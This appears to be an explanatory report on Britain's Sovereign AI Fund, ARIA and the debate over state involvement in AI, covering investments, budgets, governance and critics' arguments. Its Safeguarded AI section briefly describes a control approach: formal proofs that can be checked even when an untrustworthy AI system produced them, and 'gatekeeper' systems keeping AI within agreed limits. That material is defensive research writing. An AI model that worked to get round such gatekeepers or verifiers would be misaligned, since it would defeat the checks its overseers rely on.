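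In return for this time, the fund gets a right of first refusal on later investment in some of the companies. Kendall counted five such deals at the launch. Usually, when the company next sells shares, it has to offer the fund a chance to buy some before it turns to others. This right has limited value because it secures a place in the round but not a low price. If the computing time has made the company more valuable, the fund has to pay more for its shares. The fund does benefit from being able to watch a team work for months before deciding whether to invest.

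For companies that receive investment, the government also decides visa applications within one working day and pays for an initial ten visas for research and development staff. The speed probably matters more than the fee to a start-up competing with American laboratories for a few dozen specialists. Kendall also offered to pay the legal costs of any start-up that works with the fund and wants to "flip", or change its legal structure so that the parent company is British.

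The fund offers grants and contracts of up to £10 million for what it calls strategic assets, such as datasets and tools that other companies and researchers can use. Businesses, universities and research organisations can apply, and joint applications may include foreign companies. The fund also promises access to national datasets and help with regulators. A medical company might value access to NHS records, which cover a whole population, more than £10 million. But access to patient data depends on health bodies and the law, so the fund can only help a company request it.

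Finally, the government can become a customer. Young companies often lose public contracts because they have little turnover and no track record, and a £100 million procurement scheme that opened in August 2026 removes some of those barriers, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* reports that contracts run for one to two years and are worth up to £5 million each.

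### Companies with investment and companies with computing time

Press reports sometimes call every company that the fund has helped an investment. The fund itself distinguishes between a "portfolio company", in which it owns shares, and a "compute recipient", which has only received time on a supercomputer. The first announcement, on 16 April 2026, covered seven companies, but only Callosum received investment. The other six received computing time, as the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* makes clear:

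- Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology and disease
- Doubleword, which makes AI tasks cheaper to run
- Cosine, which builds a coding assistant
- Cursive, which builds AI for live content on the internet
- Odyssey, which develops AI that learns how the world works and predicts what will happen next
- Twig, which designs and tests microbes in automated laboratories.

By early December the government had announced investments in at least eight companies.

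| Company | Announced in 2026 | What it does | Funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April | Software that divides AI work between different types of chip | Amount not disclosed |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April | AI that learns from its own experience | British Business Bank also invested |
| Isomorphic Labs | Between April and July | AI for designing medicines | Part of a larger fundraising |
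| CuspAI | July | AI for finding new materials | $450 million Series B |
| OLIX | 30 July | Chips for running AI models | At least £100 million or $100 million |
| Potential Sciences | 5 November | AI for chemistry, based on the laws of physics | At least £10 million or $10 million |
| Fractile | 11 November | Chips for running AI models | More than £500 million, Series C |
| Agon | 23 November | Simulations for training and testing military AI | $70 million Series A |

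Sovereign AI has also invested in Isomorphic Labs, as the government announced in *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* names it as the third company to receive money, and Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers*, which lists jobs at the fund's companies, includes it too. The fund exists partly because Google bought DeepMind, so Isomorphic, which came out of that purchase, is an odd investment for it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, set up Isomorphic in London in 2021 as part of Alphabet, Google's American parent company.

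The fund's definition of British explains this. When it invested in OLIX, the government said that every company it supports has its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff in Britain, but it did not list ownership as a criterion. This is a sensible test for a policy about jobs and skills, and Isomorphic Labs easily meets it. The test fits less well with the complaint about foreign ownership, and whether such companies stay in Britain is a separate question.

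In early August the government counted 11 supported companies, five with investments and six with only computing time. Although Kendall had said at the launch that thirty more companies were in line for computing time, in its first three and a half months the fund added investments but apparently no new recipients of computing time alone. Potential Sciences later received both investment and computing time. Its founder, Hatem Helal, says the company has rewritten quantum chemistry software to run on AI processors at about a hundredth of the usual cost (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026). Free processors may be as useful to a company like this as the money.

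Three of the eight companies work on chips or the software that manages them, and three on medicines, chemistry or materials. The fund also names trust and safety as a priority, citing the AI Security Institute as a British strength, but none of the eight is mainly a safety company. Agon comes closest, since it tests whether military systems work as intended.

OLIX and Fractile are rivals that both design chips for inference, the work of running a model after it has been trained. A private venture fund usually avoids backing two direct competitors, because it would see confidential information from both. The state has a better reason to back both, since it wants Britain to have a successful chip company, whichever it is.

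The government's estimate of what such a success could be worth deserves some caution. When it announced the OLIX investment, it said the world market for AI chips would reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, so a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. But the McKinsey article it cites is about the whole semiconductor industry, including the chips in cars and washing machines, and the government gave no reason to expect a 5% share.

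### How large the fund and its investments are

Official pages give different figures for how much the fund invests in each company. In April 2026 its mission page gave a range of £1 million to £20 million. The strategy published in May set the limit at £10 million. By October the fund's homepage gave £1 million to £10 million, although its description for search engines still said £20 million. The best guide is a note to journalists in DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, which puts typical investments at around £1 million to £10 million, "though every company's circumstances will be different". So £10 million is the usual ceiling, and £20 million is probably either an abandoned limit or a rare exception.

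The same note says the fund does not comment on specific amounts, because they are commercially sensitive. Private funds do the same, but the public owns these shares, and without the amounts nobody outside government can work out how large the stakes are or whether the fund paid a fair price.

The fund's total size has also become less clear. It began with £500 million. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million, and Koopman gave the same figure on Budget day. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) put the increase announced at the Budget at £140 million. Neither department explains the £80 million difference. This is a guess, but the larger figure may include money for other kinds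 of support, since the Treasury tied its £60 million to the fund's ability to invest directly in companies.

The Cabinet Office's £140 million is the more recent official figure, and it would bring the fund to £640 million. The Treasury's figure would bring it to £560 million, so descriptions of the fund as "over £600 million" are correct only if the Cabinet Office's figure is. Either total is small for the fund's purpose. At £10 million each, £640 million would pay for 64 investments and leave nothing for second investments in the companies that do well.

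With the new money, the fund takes on a new field, which the government calls physical and industrial AI. Physical AI controls machines that act in the world, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, and industrial AI is used in places such as factories. Ministers had already shown interest in the field when Kendall launched the fund at the headquarters of Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving technology. Companies that build machines tend to need more capital than companies that write software, so £10 million will cover less of what they need.

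The fund also appears to have moved to the Cabinet Office after the break-up of DSIT in July. The Cabinet Office has published the fund's announcements since August, some jointly with the new business department.

### Fractile and Agon

Fractile, based in London and Bristol, wants to make AI models run faster and use less energy. Its funding round in November 2026 raised more than the fund's entire original budget. The government described the round as "worth over £500 million" and put the company's value at more than £5 billion. This matches the dollar figures in *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), since at about $1.35 to the pound, $720 million is £533 million and $7 billion is £5.2 billion.

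A few days earlier, The Telegraph had reported that the fund was putting "hundreds of millions of pounds" into the company, according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. That would be at least £200 million, or 20 times the fund's usual limit, 40% of its original budget and more than a third of the entire round. The government has not said how much the fund invested, so outsiders cannot rule this out. But many private investors shared the round, and the most likely explanation is that someone confused the size of the round with the state's share of it. The British Business Bank also invested, but its money does not come from the fund.

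At the usual ceiling, the fund's share would be tiny:

£10 million / £5 billion = 0.002, or 0.2%

The same £10 million would be about 2% of the money Fractile raised. Even £20 million would buy only 0.4% of the company. If Fractile tripled in value and new investors did not dilute the state's holding, a £10 million stake, or 0.2%, would be worth £30 million. That is a good return for a fund, but too small to support the government's claim that such returns will "directly benefit British workers". A 0.2% stake also would not give the state a say in whether Fractile sells itself to a foreign buyer.

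Fractile did not obviously need public money either. HedgeCo.Net's *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026) names four American firms, Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint, as leading the round. The backers also included BlackRock, Alphabet's CapitalG and Balderton. Balderton is Wise's own firm, which raises a question about conflicts of interest. The American-led round supports the fund's complaint that British companies grow on foreign capital, but also shows how little a fund of this size can do about it. Ministers may have hoped that the state's endorsement would encourage Fractile to expand in Bristol, but the company already planned to do so.

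Timing made a large difference to what public money could buy. In May 2026, a month after the fund's launch, Fractile raised about $220 million at a value of roughly $1 billion. At that price, £10 million would have bought about 1.4% of the company, and by November those shares would have been worth around £60 million. The choice looks easier in hindsight than it would have in May, when Fractile had no product on the market. It still has none, and plans to launch its first chip in 2027. Still, the comparison supports the fund's stated preference for early investment, which the Fractile deal did not follow.

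Agon, whose funding round the government announced twelve days later, is closer to the original plan. Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, and Junaid Hussain, who co-founded the defence company Cambridge Aerospace, started it to build what the government calls a "virtual battlefield". Training military AI systems in the real world is slow and expensive, but in Agon's simulations developers can repeatedly test them against situations such as a drone attack or an enemy's attempt to cut their communications.

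This was the fund's first joint investment with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which puts public money into technology with both civilian and military uses. Private backers included Northzone, Lakestar and Lux Capital, and the round valued Agon at $450 million, or about £333 million. If that figure includes the new money, £10 million would buy 3% of the company, 15 times the share it would buy in Fractile. It would also make up nearly a fifth of the $70 million round.

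Agon also shows how loosely people use the word "sovereign". Narayan spoke of sovereign defence AI for Britain, while Constant said that the company, which has a second office in Berlin, was building its systems "in Europe, for Europe". The two aims are compatible as long as Britain and its European allies want the same things from the company, but a small British shareholding would not settle a disagreement between them.

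## ARIA and the case for public funding of high-risk research

The Sovereign AI Fund buys shares on the same terms as private investors, so it mostly supports ideas that somebody already expects to make money. Many ideas never reach that stage. A company has little reason to pay for research that may take fifteen years and that its competitors can copy. A public grant committee can wait longer, but its members usually want evidence that a project will work. ARIA exists to fund research that companies and grant committees would both turn down.

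Suppose a research programme costs £50 million and has a one in ten chance of producing something worth £1 billion to the country. It will probably fail, so a cautious committee would reject it. But a funder that backed ten such programmes would spend £500 million and, on average, get one success worth £1 billion. The argument depends on the odds, which nobody can measure in advance. At one in twenty, the funder would only break even on average.

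ARIA's leaders make much the same case. Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive, wrote in ARIA's latest annual report that in advanced research "a well-understood failure is often the most direct path to progress". But Fisher does not want every funder to work this way. In evidence to the House of Lords in September 2026, Fisher said ARIA could not exist without UKRI, which funds the basic science and long-term facilities ARIA draws on (Times Higher Education, *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, 2026).

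### The American model

The main evidence for this kind of agency comes from DARPA, the American defence research agency founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. *R&D Moonshot?*, a report by the consultancy Frontier Economics, credits DARPA with work that led to the internet and GPS.

The internet is the best-known example. DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) traces it to J.C.R. Licklider, a programme manager in the 1960s. Researchers wanted computers in distant laboratories to share information, but a network built like the telephone system could fail if one connection point broke. The solution was packet switching, which divides a message into small pieces that travel separately through the network. The first signal travelled between two Californian research centres on 29 October 1969. The network began with four computers, and few companies would have seen a market in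 it.

British ministers wanted to copy how DARPA works as well as what it funds. The House of Lords Library's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* lists "significant autonomy" for programme managers, flexible funding and a "tolerance to failure" among the features they wanted. They also wanted people with DARPA experience. Their first choice to run ARIA was Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, but Ilan Gur, an American entrepreneur, became its founding chief executive. Fisher, who succeeded Gur, used to run DARPA's Information Innovation Office.

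The comparison has limits. DARPA works for the American armed forces, which can buy what it invents, while ARIA has no such customer and must find companies or public bodies to take up its results. DARPA also has nearly 70 years of work from which to pick its successes, and a list of them is little guide to how often it failed. Fisher told the Lords that ARIA "still has to prove its existence".

### How ARIA runs a programme

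ARIA hires scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs as Programme Directors and gives them wide freedom over how to spend a programme's budget. A director starts with an "opportunity space", an important area of research that too few people are exploring. The director writes a thesis for a programme within it that explains the goal and how ARIA might reach it. ARIA publishes the thesis and invites criticism. The goal has to change people's view of what is possible, have very large potential benefits and be unlikely to be reached without ARIA.

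ARIA next invites research teams, which it calls Creators, to apply for money. They can come from universities, companies or charities, in Britain or abroad. The 2022 Act exempted ARIA from the usual public tendering rules when it buys research, which helps it sign contracts quickly. Directors follow the work closely and can expand, redirect or stop a project. In 2025–26 ARIA responded to 96% of its teams' quarterly reports within 30 working days.

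ARIA also pays engineers to remove practical obstacles. One team working on Arctic observation took three months to go from an idea to a battery prototype ready for field use. ARIA estimates that this could have taken up to four years with traditional funding, though nobody can check that estimate.

Giving one person so much control makes a programme dependent on them. Work on a programme about how societies make collective decisions has paused because its director is on extended leave. By March 2026, ARIA had 15 programmes and 86 staff, and was supporting more than 200 research teams.

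### The 2022 Act, the sponsor and the leadership

Under section 3 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ARIA "may give particular weight to the potential for significant benefits" from research that "carries a high risk of failure". Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, wrote in the annual report that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk. But section 3 only permits this, so ARIA could become more cautious without breaking the law. The section still gives ARIA's leaders a good answer when someone calls a failed project a waste of public money.

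Ministers can give ARIA binding orders only when they consider this "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". They can also influence it by attaching conditions to its grant, appointing its chair, approving staff pay and dismissing non-executive board members on any grounds they think appropriate. ARIA must give them nearly any information they request about its work.

The public has no equivalent right, because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers only certain public bodies and Parliament did not add ARIA to them. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* amended several other laws, including those on public records and data protection, but did not amend the Freedom of Information Act.

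Section 8 allows ministers to dissolve ARIA by regulations if both Houses of Parliament approve, but not "within ten years after the date on which this Act is passed", which rules out this route until 24 February 2032. AISI has no such protection. Parliament could still pass a new Act to abolish ARIA sooner, and a hostile government could cut its funding, because section 4 lets ministers make grants without requiring them to.

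DSIT sponsored ARIA until the reorganisation of July 2026. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *What does the new Government mean for R&D?* reports that a written statement to the Lords gave the "science and innovation portfolio" to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), so BIST is almost certainly ARIA's new sponsor. The move would have needed no new law, because the Act refers only to "the Secretary of State", which can mean any Secretary of State.

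Fisher, a computer scientist specialising in cybersecurity, became chief executive on 2 February 2026. Clifford was due to chair ARIA until August 2030, but he resigned before Fisher's hearing on 8 September 2026, after critics accused him of creating a conflict of interest by taking a senior role at Anthropic. Fisher told the Lords that ARIA had no part in that decision and that its chair must not have conflicts that hinder the agency. On 4 September, the Commons science committee had written to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in a letter headed *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The Secretary of State chooses the next chair.

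ARIA's budget for 2026/27 is £220 million, 44% more than it spent the year before.

### Safeguarded AI

AISI's tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but cannot rule it out. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and ends in 2027, started as an attempt to obtain a stronger kind of assurance, a mathematical proof. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad". Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) described the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

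- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people are willing to accept
- a verifier, which provides a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Britain's electricity grid runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz, and a simplified version of it shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.2 hertz of 50. According to the world model, an AI controller removes a tenth of any deviation each second, and changes in demand add at most 0.02 hertz. If the deviation is now *d*, a second later it will be at most:

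0.9*d* + 0.02

If *d* starts at 0.2 or less, the next deviation is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so the frequency never leaves the safe range. This short proof covers an unlimited number of situations, which testing could not do. A simple program can also check it, so it does not matter whether a person or an untrustworthy AI system found it. Real systems need much longer proofs, and often people can prove only that the chance of harm is below a certain level.

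The weak point is the world model. If the failure of a power station can add 0.05 hertz, the deviation could reach 0.23 hertz even if the proof is correct. People therefore have to check the model and the specification carefully, and the programme funds tools to help them. Writing a specification is also far easier for a power grid than for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" to keep other AI systems within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped that successful examples would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

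ARIA has since changed most of this plan. It had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI models for the work, but commercial models improved faster than Dalrymple expected and looked likely to gain the same abilities soon. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues shortly before applications closed that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Ant Rowstron, then the chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Gur agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's software tools.

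ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for uses such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan had assumed developers might not make dangerous models openly available, and that events had disproved this. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director that year, gave as another reason that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

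The programme now aims to produce free, open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write software and prove that it works as intended. In a DARPA programme that Fisher once led, teams of expert attackers failed to break software with this kind of proof, even on a crewed helicopter. The proofs took so much human work that few organisations could afford them, and Ammann expects AI to make them much cheaper. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof of its security, to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

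ARIA let the teams it had already funded to work on other uses finish their work. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. A later funding call, open until 1 July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify critical software and others to try to break it.

The new plan is easier to achieve and more urgent, given how quickly AI has improved at hacking. It is also less ambitious about AI itself, because proving that a firewall has no flaws of a certain kind protects the network behind it but does not restrain the AI system that wrote the firewall, or any other AI system.

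### Scaling Compute

In October 2024, ARIA (2024) put the cost of training the largest AI models at more than £100 million and set out to cut the cost of the hardware to less than a thousandth. If the total cost fell that much, a university department could train such a model for about £100,000. Suraj Bramhavar, the Programme Director, awarded almost £50 million to 12 projects. Fractile received £5 million for one of them (Tech.eu, *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme*, 2024), two years before the Sovereign AI Fund invested in the company.

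Ordinary digital chips use energy to suppress noise, so that every signal is clearly a 0 or a 1. Some project teams want to use noise and other physical effects to do part of the calculation instead. Others work on moving data between chips, or on software that predicts the speed, cost and power use of a new design before anyone pays to make it.

A target of making hardware 1,000 times cheaper is hard to judge because ordinary hardware also gets cheaper. If the cost of ordinary hardware fell tenfold during the programme, a new chip that met the original target would be only 100 times cheaper than its competitors. ARIA therefore began to compare its projects with the latest commercial systems.

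Cheaper chips also do little to reduce the price of a complete system if its other parts stay expensive. Suppose processors make up 60% of the cost, and memory, networking, power and cooling the rest. If the processors became 1,000 times cheaper, the new cost would be:

0.4 + 0.6/1,000 ≈ 0.4

The whole system would still cost 40% as much as before, which is a saving of 2.5 times.

This is the reason for the Scaling Inference Lab, which ARIA announced in February 2026 with £50 million of its own money. BIST has added £20 million. CommonAI, a community interest company, runs the lab and plans to build a new rack of computers every six months. Each rack contains one unproven technology, runs real AI models and gives ARIA a direct comparison with commercial systems. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* lists four so far:

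| Technology partner | What the lab is testing |
|---|---|
| Quettaflop AI | Dividing a model's work among older or cheaper chips |
| Callosum | Combining different types of chip and giving each the work that suits it |
| Oriole Networks | Switching data between machines with light |
| Lumai | Using light for the calculations themselves |

ARIA described the programme's progress in *Scaling Compute* (September 2026) but reported no measured cut in cost. By Lumai's own figures, its technology can reduce a data centre's power use by 90% and run 50 times faster, but a 90% cut in power is only a tenfold improvement in one part of the cost. Fractile's rise in value reflects what investors think its chips will do, not measured results.

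In 2024 the programme's target concerned the cost of training AI models, but the 2026 account describes it as the cost of running them, which is also what the lab tests. The change makes commercial sense because a popular model runs billions of times after training. It also makes it harder to judge whether the programme has achieved what it promised.

### Secrecy, slow spending and uncertain results

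ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law has attracted criticism since before the agency opened. Ministers argued that answering requests would take up too much of a small agency's time, though DARPA operates under the American equivalent. Hansard's *ARIA* (2025) records the Labour minister telling the Lords in July 2025 that ARIA was committed to transparency. It publishes information about its programmes in annual reports, a corporate plan and quarterly disclosures, and follows a separate law on environmental information. A peer replied that this drew attention to the exemption, and reminded the minister that Labour's front bench had voted against it in opposition. The environmental law would help someone asking about ARIA's climate research, but would rarely help someone asking why ARIA chose one chip company over another.

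The criticism that ARIA spends slowly applies more to its early years than to its latest accounts. In 2024–25 it spent only £30.7 million, barely half of it on research.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | £30.7 million | £152.3 million |
| Research and development | £16.5 million (54%) | £128.5 million (84%) |
| Staff | £6.4 million | £10.4 million |
| Other operating costs | £7.7 million | £13.3 million |
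| New funding agreements | £295 million | £221 million |

Even in 2025–26, ARIA spent £31.7 million less than the £183.9 million that Parliament had authorised. It said that it does not try to spend up to its limit because it adjusts funding as results come in. This is reasonable, since an agency that had to spend all its money by the end of March would have a reason to keep funding weak projects. The low spending in 2024–25 also looks less worrying because ARIA signed £295 million of agreements that year, and research contracts pay out over several years.

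In September 2026, peers were more concerned about who benefits. Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of ARIA's "activation partners", the organisations that help turn its research into companies, were American. He feared that they would become "acquisition partners", helping foreign investors buy ARIA's best discoveries. Fisher answered that the partners must set up operations in Britain and spend ARIA's money there, and that a company's survival matters more than where its investors come from. She added that keeping companies in Britain is "not only" ARIA's responsibility. ARIA can set conditions on its money, but those conditions do not stop a successful company from later selling itself to a foreign buyer.

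The money is also unevenly spread within Britain. In 2025–26 London received 31.5% of ARIA's research funding by value and the East of England, which includes Cambridge, 27.6%. The North East received 0.7%, while 14.6% went abroad. Fisher admitted that "we are not where we want to be" and said ARIA was changing how it hires.

The hardest criticism to answer is that nobody can yet tell whether ARIA works. It can report that it launched eight programmes against a target of seven, or that one partner has helped to start 26 companies, but these figures measure activity. ARIA replies that it now evaluates every programme once a year, and that its success will show in the lives and industries it changes. Even that may not settle the matter for a long time, because luck could easily hide the difference between a good agency and a bad one. If each of its 15 programmes had a one in ten chance of a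 breakthrough, which would make them good value in the earlier example, there would still be a 21% chance that all of them failed (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). If the chance were only one in fifty, which would make them poor value, there would be a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough.

Outside scrutiny has so far done little to fill the gap. The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts, and ARIA reports a clean opinion, but the audit does not assess whether the research was worth paying for. The Lords questioned ARIA's leaders in 2024 and 2026, and the Commons did so in 2025. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) labels the hearing a "non-inquiry session" in its heading.

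## Critics who want the state to do less and critics who want far more

The three bodies have produced few results so far, so their critics argue mostly about what a government should do in AI. Some think the state should buy AI, remove whatever stops companies from building it and set the rules, but leave ownership and model-building to private firms. Others think the present bodies are far too small to make Britain independent, and want the state to own large computing facilities or develop models itself. Several critics on both sides admire AISI, so most of the argument is about the Sovereign AI Fund and what the government should do alongside it or in its place.

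### The case for leaving AI to private companies

Ministers said that Britain had to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" to shape the technology's future. In January 2025, when the fund was only a recommendation in Matt Clifford's plan, Bhatti rejected that reasoning in *Why The Pursuit of Sovereign AI is Not the Right Call*. Bhatti, who writes for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argued that influence over the rules comes from economic weight and credibility more than from owning the technology. The European Union has only two globally competitive AI companies, by Bhatti's count, but its laws on data and AI bind firms far beyond Europe. Britain helped set up an international network of AI safety institutes without a leading AI industry behind it. Bhatti wanted ministers to concentrate on infrastructure and on using AI early, which would give officials practical experience to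 bring to international talks.

The argument is stronger against a British rival to ChatGPT than against the fund ministers launched, which mostly backs chip designers and scientific software. The European example also depends on a market of about 450 million people, which is too large for foreign companies to leave. Britain's market is less than a sixth of that size.

A state that buys shares also has to choose companies, and officials may not know enough to choose well. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among many people, and that no central office can collect it. Losses eventually stop a private investor who backs the wrong chip company, but an official who does so loses taxpayers' money and may be tempted to put in more to avoid admitting the mistake. The fund tries to address this by employing venture capitalists and investing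 only alongside private investors. But if it relies on private investors' judgement to make a deal safe, the state has to explain why the deal needs public money. A writer for 150sec, a technology news site, called it a "vanity investment fund" and complained that it had said little about how it makes its choices.

Public money can also displace private money. Suppose a start-up wants to raise £50 million. If private investors offer £40 million, £10 million from the state completes the round. If they offer £60 million, the state's £10 million only pushes out a private investor. The country still gains if that investor then backs another British company, but not if they back one in California. Critics think private investors often offer enough without the state, because British AI companies raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to IT Pro's *UK government targets 'sovereign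 AI' gains*.

The fund is too small to displace much of that money or add much to the total, so its supporters have to show that it picks unusually important companies or gives them help that money cannot buy.

Dean Baker, an American economist, raised a different objection in a debate about a similar policy in the United States. He argued that government shareholdings give power over AI companies to whoever is in office, including leaders the policy's supporters distrust. He thought skilled scientists and cheap energy would do more for the industry.

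### Energy, planning and tax

Energy is the market-first critics' best example of an obstacle that only government can remove. On 9 April 2026, a week before the fund's launch, came the news that OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, a project to build AI infrastructure in Britain. European Business Magazine's *The UK Just Launched a £500m AI Fund* gives energy costs and uncertainty about regulation as the reasons. Computer Weekly reported estimates by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, of what it costs to power a 100-megawatt data centre for a year:

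| Country | Annual cost of power |
|---|---|
| Britain | £226.5 million |
| France | £156.3 million |
| Sweden | £67 million |

Subsidies to remove this disadvantage would be expensive. The fund's original £500 million would cover the difference between British and Swedish costs at one such data centre for about three years. Reforms that cost the Treasury less may also matter more. A data centre earns nothing until it is connected to the grid, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, used a financial model of data centres to find that the wait for power matters most, with energy prices and tax secondary.

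In *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Prime Minister, recommends faster grid connections for AI data centres, rules that let them generate their own electricity, and quicker planning decisions on large projects.

The argument about tax is weaker. The 150sec article compares Britain's 25% corporation tax with California's 8.84%, but companies in California also pay federal tax at 21%. Because they can deduct the state tax first, the combined rate is about 28%, which is higher than Britain's. The article also mentions 6,000 company directors who have moved abroad since late 2023, but it does not say how many ran AI companies.

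Nick Clegg, a former Deputy Prime Minister who later worked for Meta, blames policy for the lack of a British foundation model. In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, he pointed to expensive energy and to the government's support for copyright holders against AI developers. He called the sovereignty debate "slightly dishonest" and said that "no one in their right mind" would train a large language model in Britain. But Cosine, which received computing time through the fund, is training a coding model with support from organisations including BT, Lloyds and NatWest, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*.

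Clegg recommends running open-weight models on British computers, even though the best of these models are Chinese. He is on the board of Nscale, a British company that builds data centres, so he has an interest in that outcome.

### How defenders answer the market-first critics

The government does not dispute the £6 billion, but answers that too many British companies still fail to turn good research into large businesses. The law firm Travers Smith agrees, but its *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* says that a fund investing up to £10 million at a time "does not obviously fix" the shortage of money for later funding rounds. The European Union's planned Scaleup Europe Fund, by comparison, will have €5 billion and make investments of €100 million or more.

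Ministers have looked to private savings to fill that gap. *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, promised legal reforms in June 2026 to steer pension funds towards British technology companies. Seventeen large pension providers had already signed a voluntary agreement. Pension investment would raise far more than the Sovereign AI Fund could, but savers would carry the risk.

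Defenders have a stronger case for funding things that many companies need but none wants to pay for alone than for buying shares. A company that assembles a large scientific dataset bears the whole cost, while its competitors may share the benefit. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes grants for AI datasets and automated laboratories, and justifies them on the grounds that some of the inputs start-ups need "don't exist yet". Even economists who dislike state shareholdings usually accept this kind of spending if other companies can use the result. AISI's tests have a similar justification, since everyone benefits from knowing that a model is dangerous but no single customer would pay to find out.

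### The case for a much larger public effort

The case for independence grew stronger in 2026, when the American government temporarily limited access to new models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says the decision was apparently the White House's alone. A hospital or bank that had built its work around one of these models could have lost access to it without Britain having any say.

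Britain also depends on American companies for the computers that run AI. Amazon and Microsoft together control up to 80% of the British cloud computing market. The New Statesman cites a finding by the competition regulator that British customers overpay by at least £500 million a year because of restrictive licences, so the yearly loss may equal the fund's entire initial budget.

Keeping data in Britain does not remove the dependence. The House of Lords Library explains that the US government can use the CLOUD Act of 2018 to require a company based in the United States to hand over data it stores abroad.

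In *The Moonshot*, Leicht makes the most demanding version of the argument. If the most advanced models turn out to be far more valuable than those just behind them, and America proves an unreliable supplier, a country without its own frontier model is at the mercy of those who have one and would have to build its own at almost any cost. Leicht was once among the critics who accept this logic but doubt its premises. They argue that slightly older models may be good enough, America may keep its promises, or a new technical approach may let other countries catch up. Leicht now thinks the evidence increasingly points to the worst case.

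Measurement can partly answer whether slightly older models are good enough. AISI found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests that a country without its own frontier model need not be helpless. Britain can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but if the developer, probably a Chinese company, stopped publishing new ones, the British copy would fall further behind each month.

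### What the state might own

In September 2026 British technology executives wrote to the government asking for £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, warning that the country risked losing "resilience and influence" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). Some of their companies would presumably compete for the money. The sum is 40 times the fund's original budget and about a third of the £58.5 billion that DSIT planned to spend on research and development over the four years from April 2026. It would still not match the funding of the leading private companies. OpenAI raised $122 billion, or roughly £90 billion, in its latest fundraising, according to *UK wants to build sovereign AI* (2026).

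Writers on the left want public ownership for a further reason. Shearer and Davies, in the journal *Renewal*, worry that America's largest technology companies and its government are growing closer, and warn that British humility about AI "risks shading into deference". An editorial in The Guardian called for a public cloud, public money for open-source models and new institutions to direct the technology towards social ends. On this view, a small stake in a private company would not achieve those ends, because its managers will still serve customers who can pay.

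A public cloud would let the government run AI without renting computing power from American companies. It would still need foreign chips, and the state would have to run it as reliably as Amazon does while competing with Amazon for staff.

Other proposals would have countries share the cost. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want member governments to pay jointly for a large computing centre and research staff, and to share the results. Their model is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments fund together because none could easily afford it alone. Unlike the discovery of a new particle, a powerful AI model might give one member an advantage over another, so governments would have to agree in advance on who could use it and who could switch it off.

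Chatham House makes the more modest proposal that Britain should have enough computing power at home to keep critical AI services running, rather than try to outbuild America or China. Any surplus would go to start-ups, universities and technology shared with other middle-sized powers. The fund could also back open-source developers in Europe and the Commonwealth. The cost would depend on which services count as critical, and a government could start with a short list.

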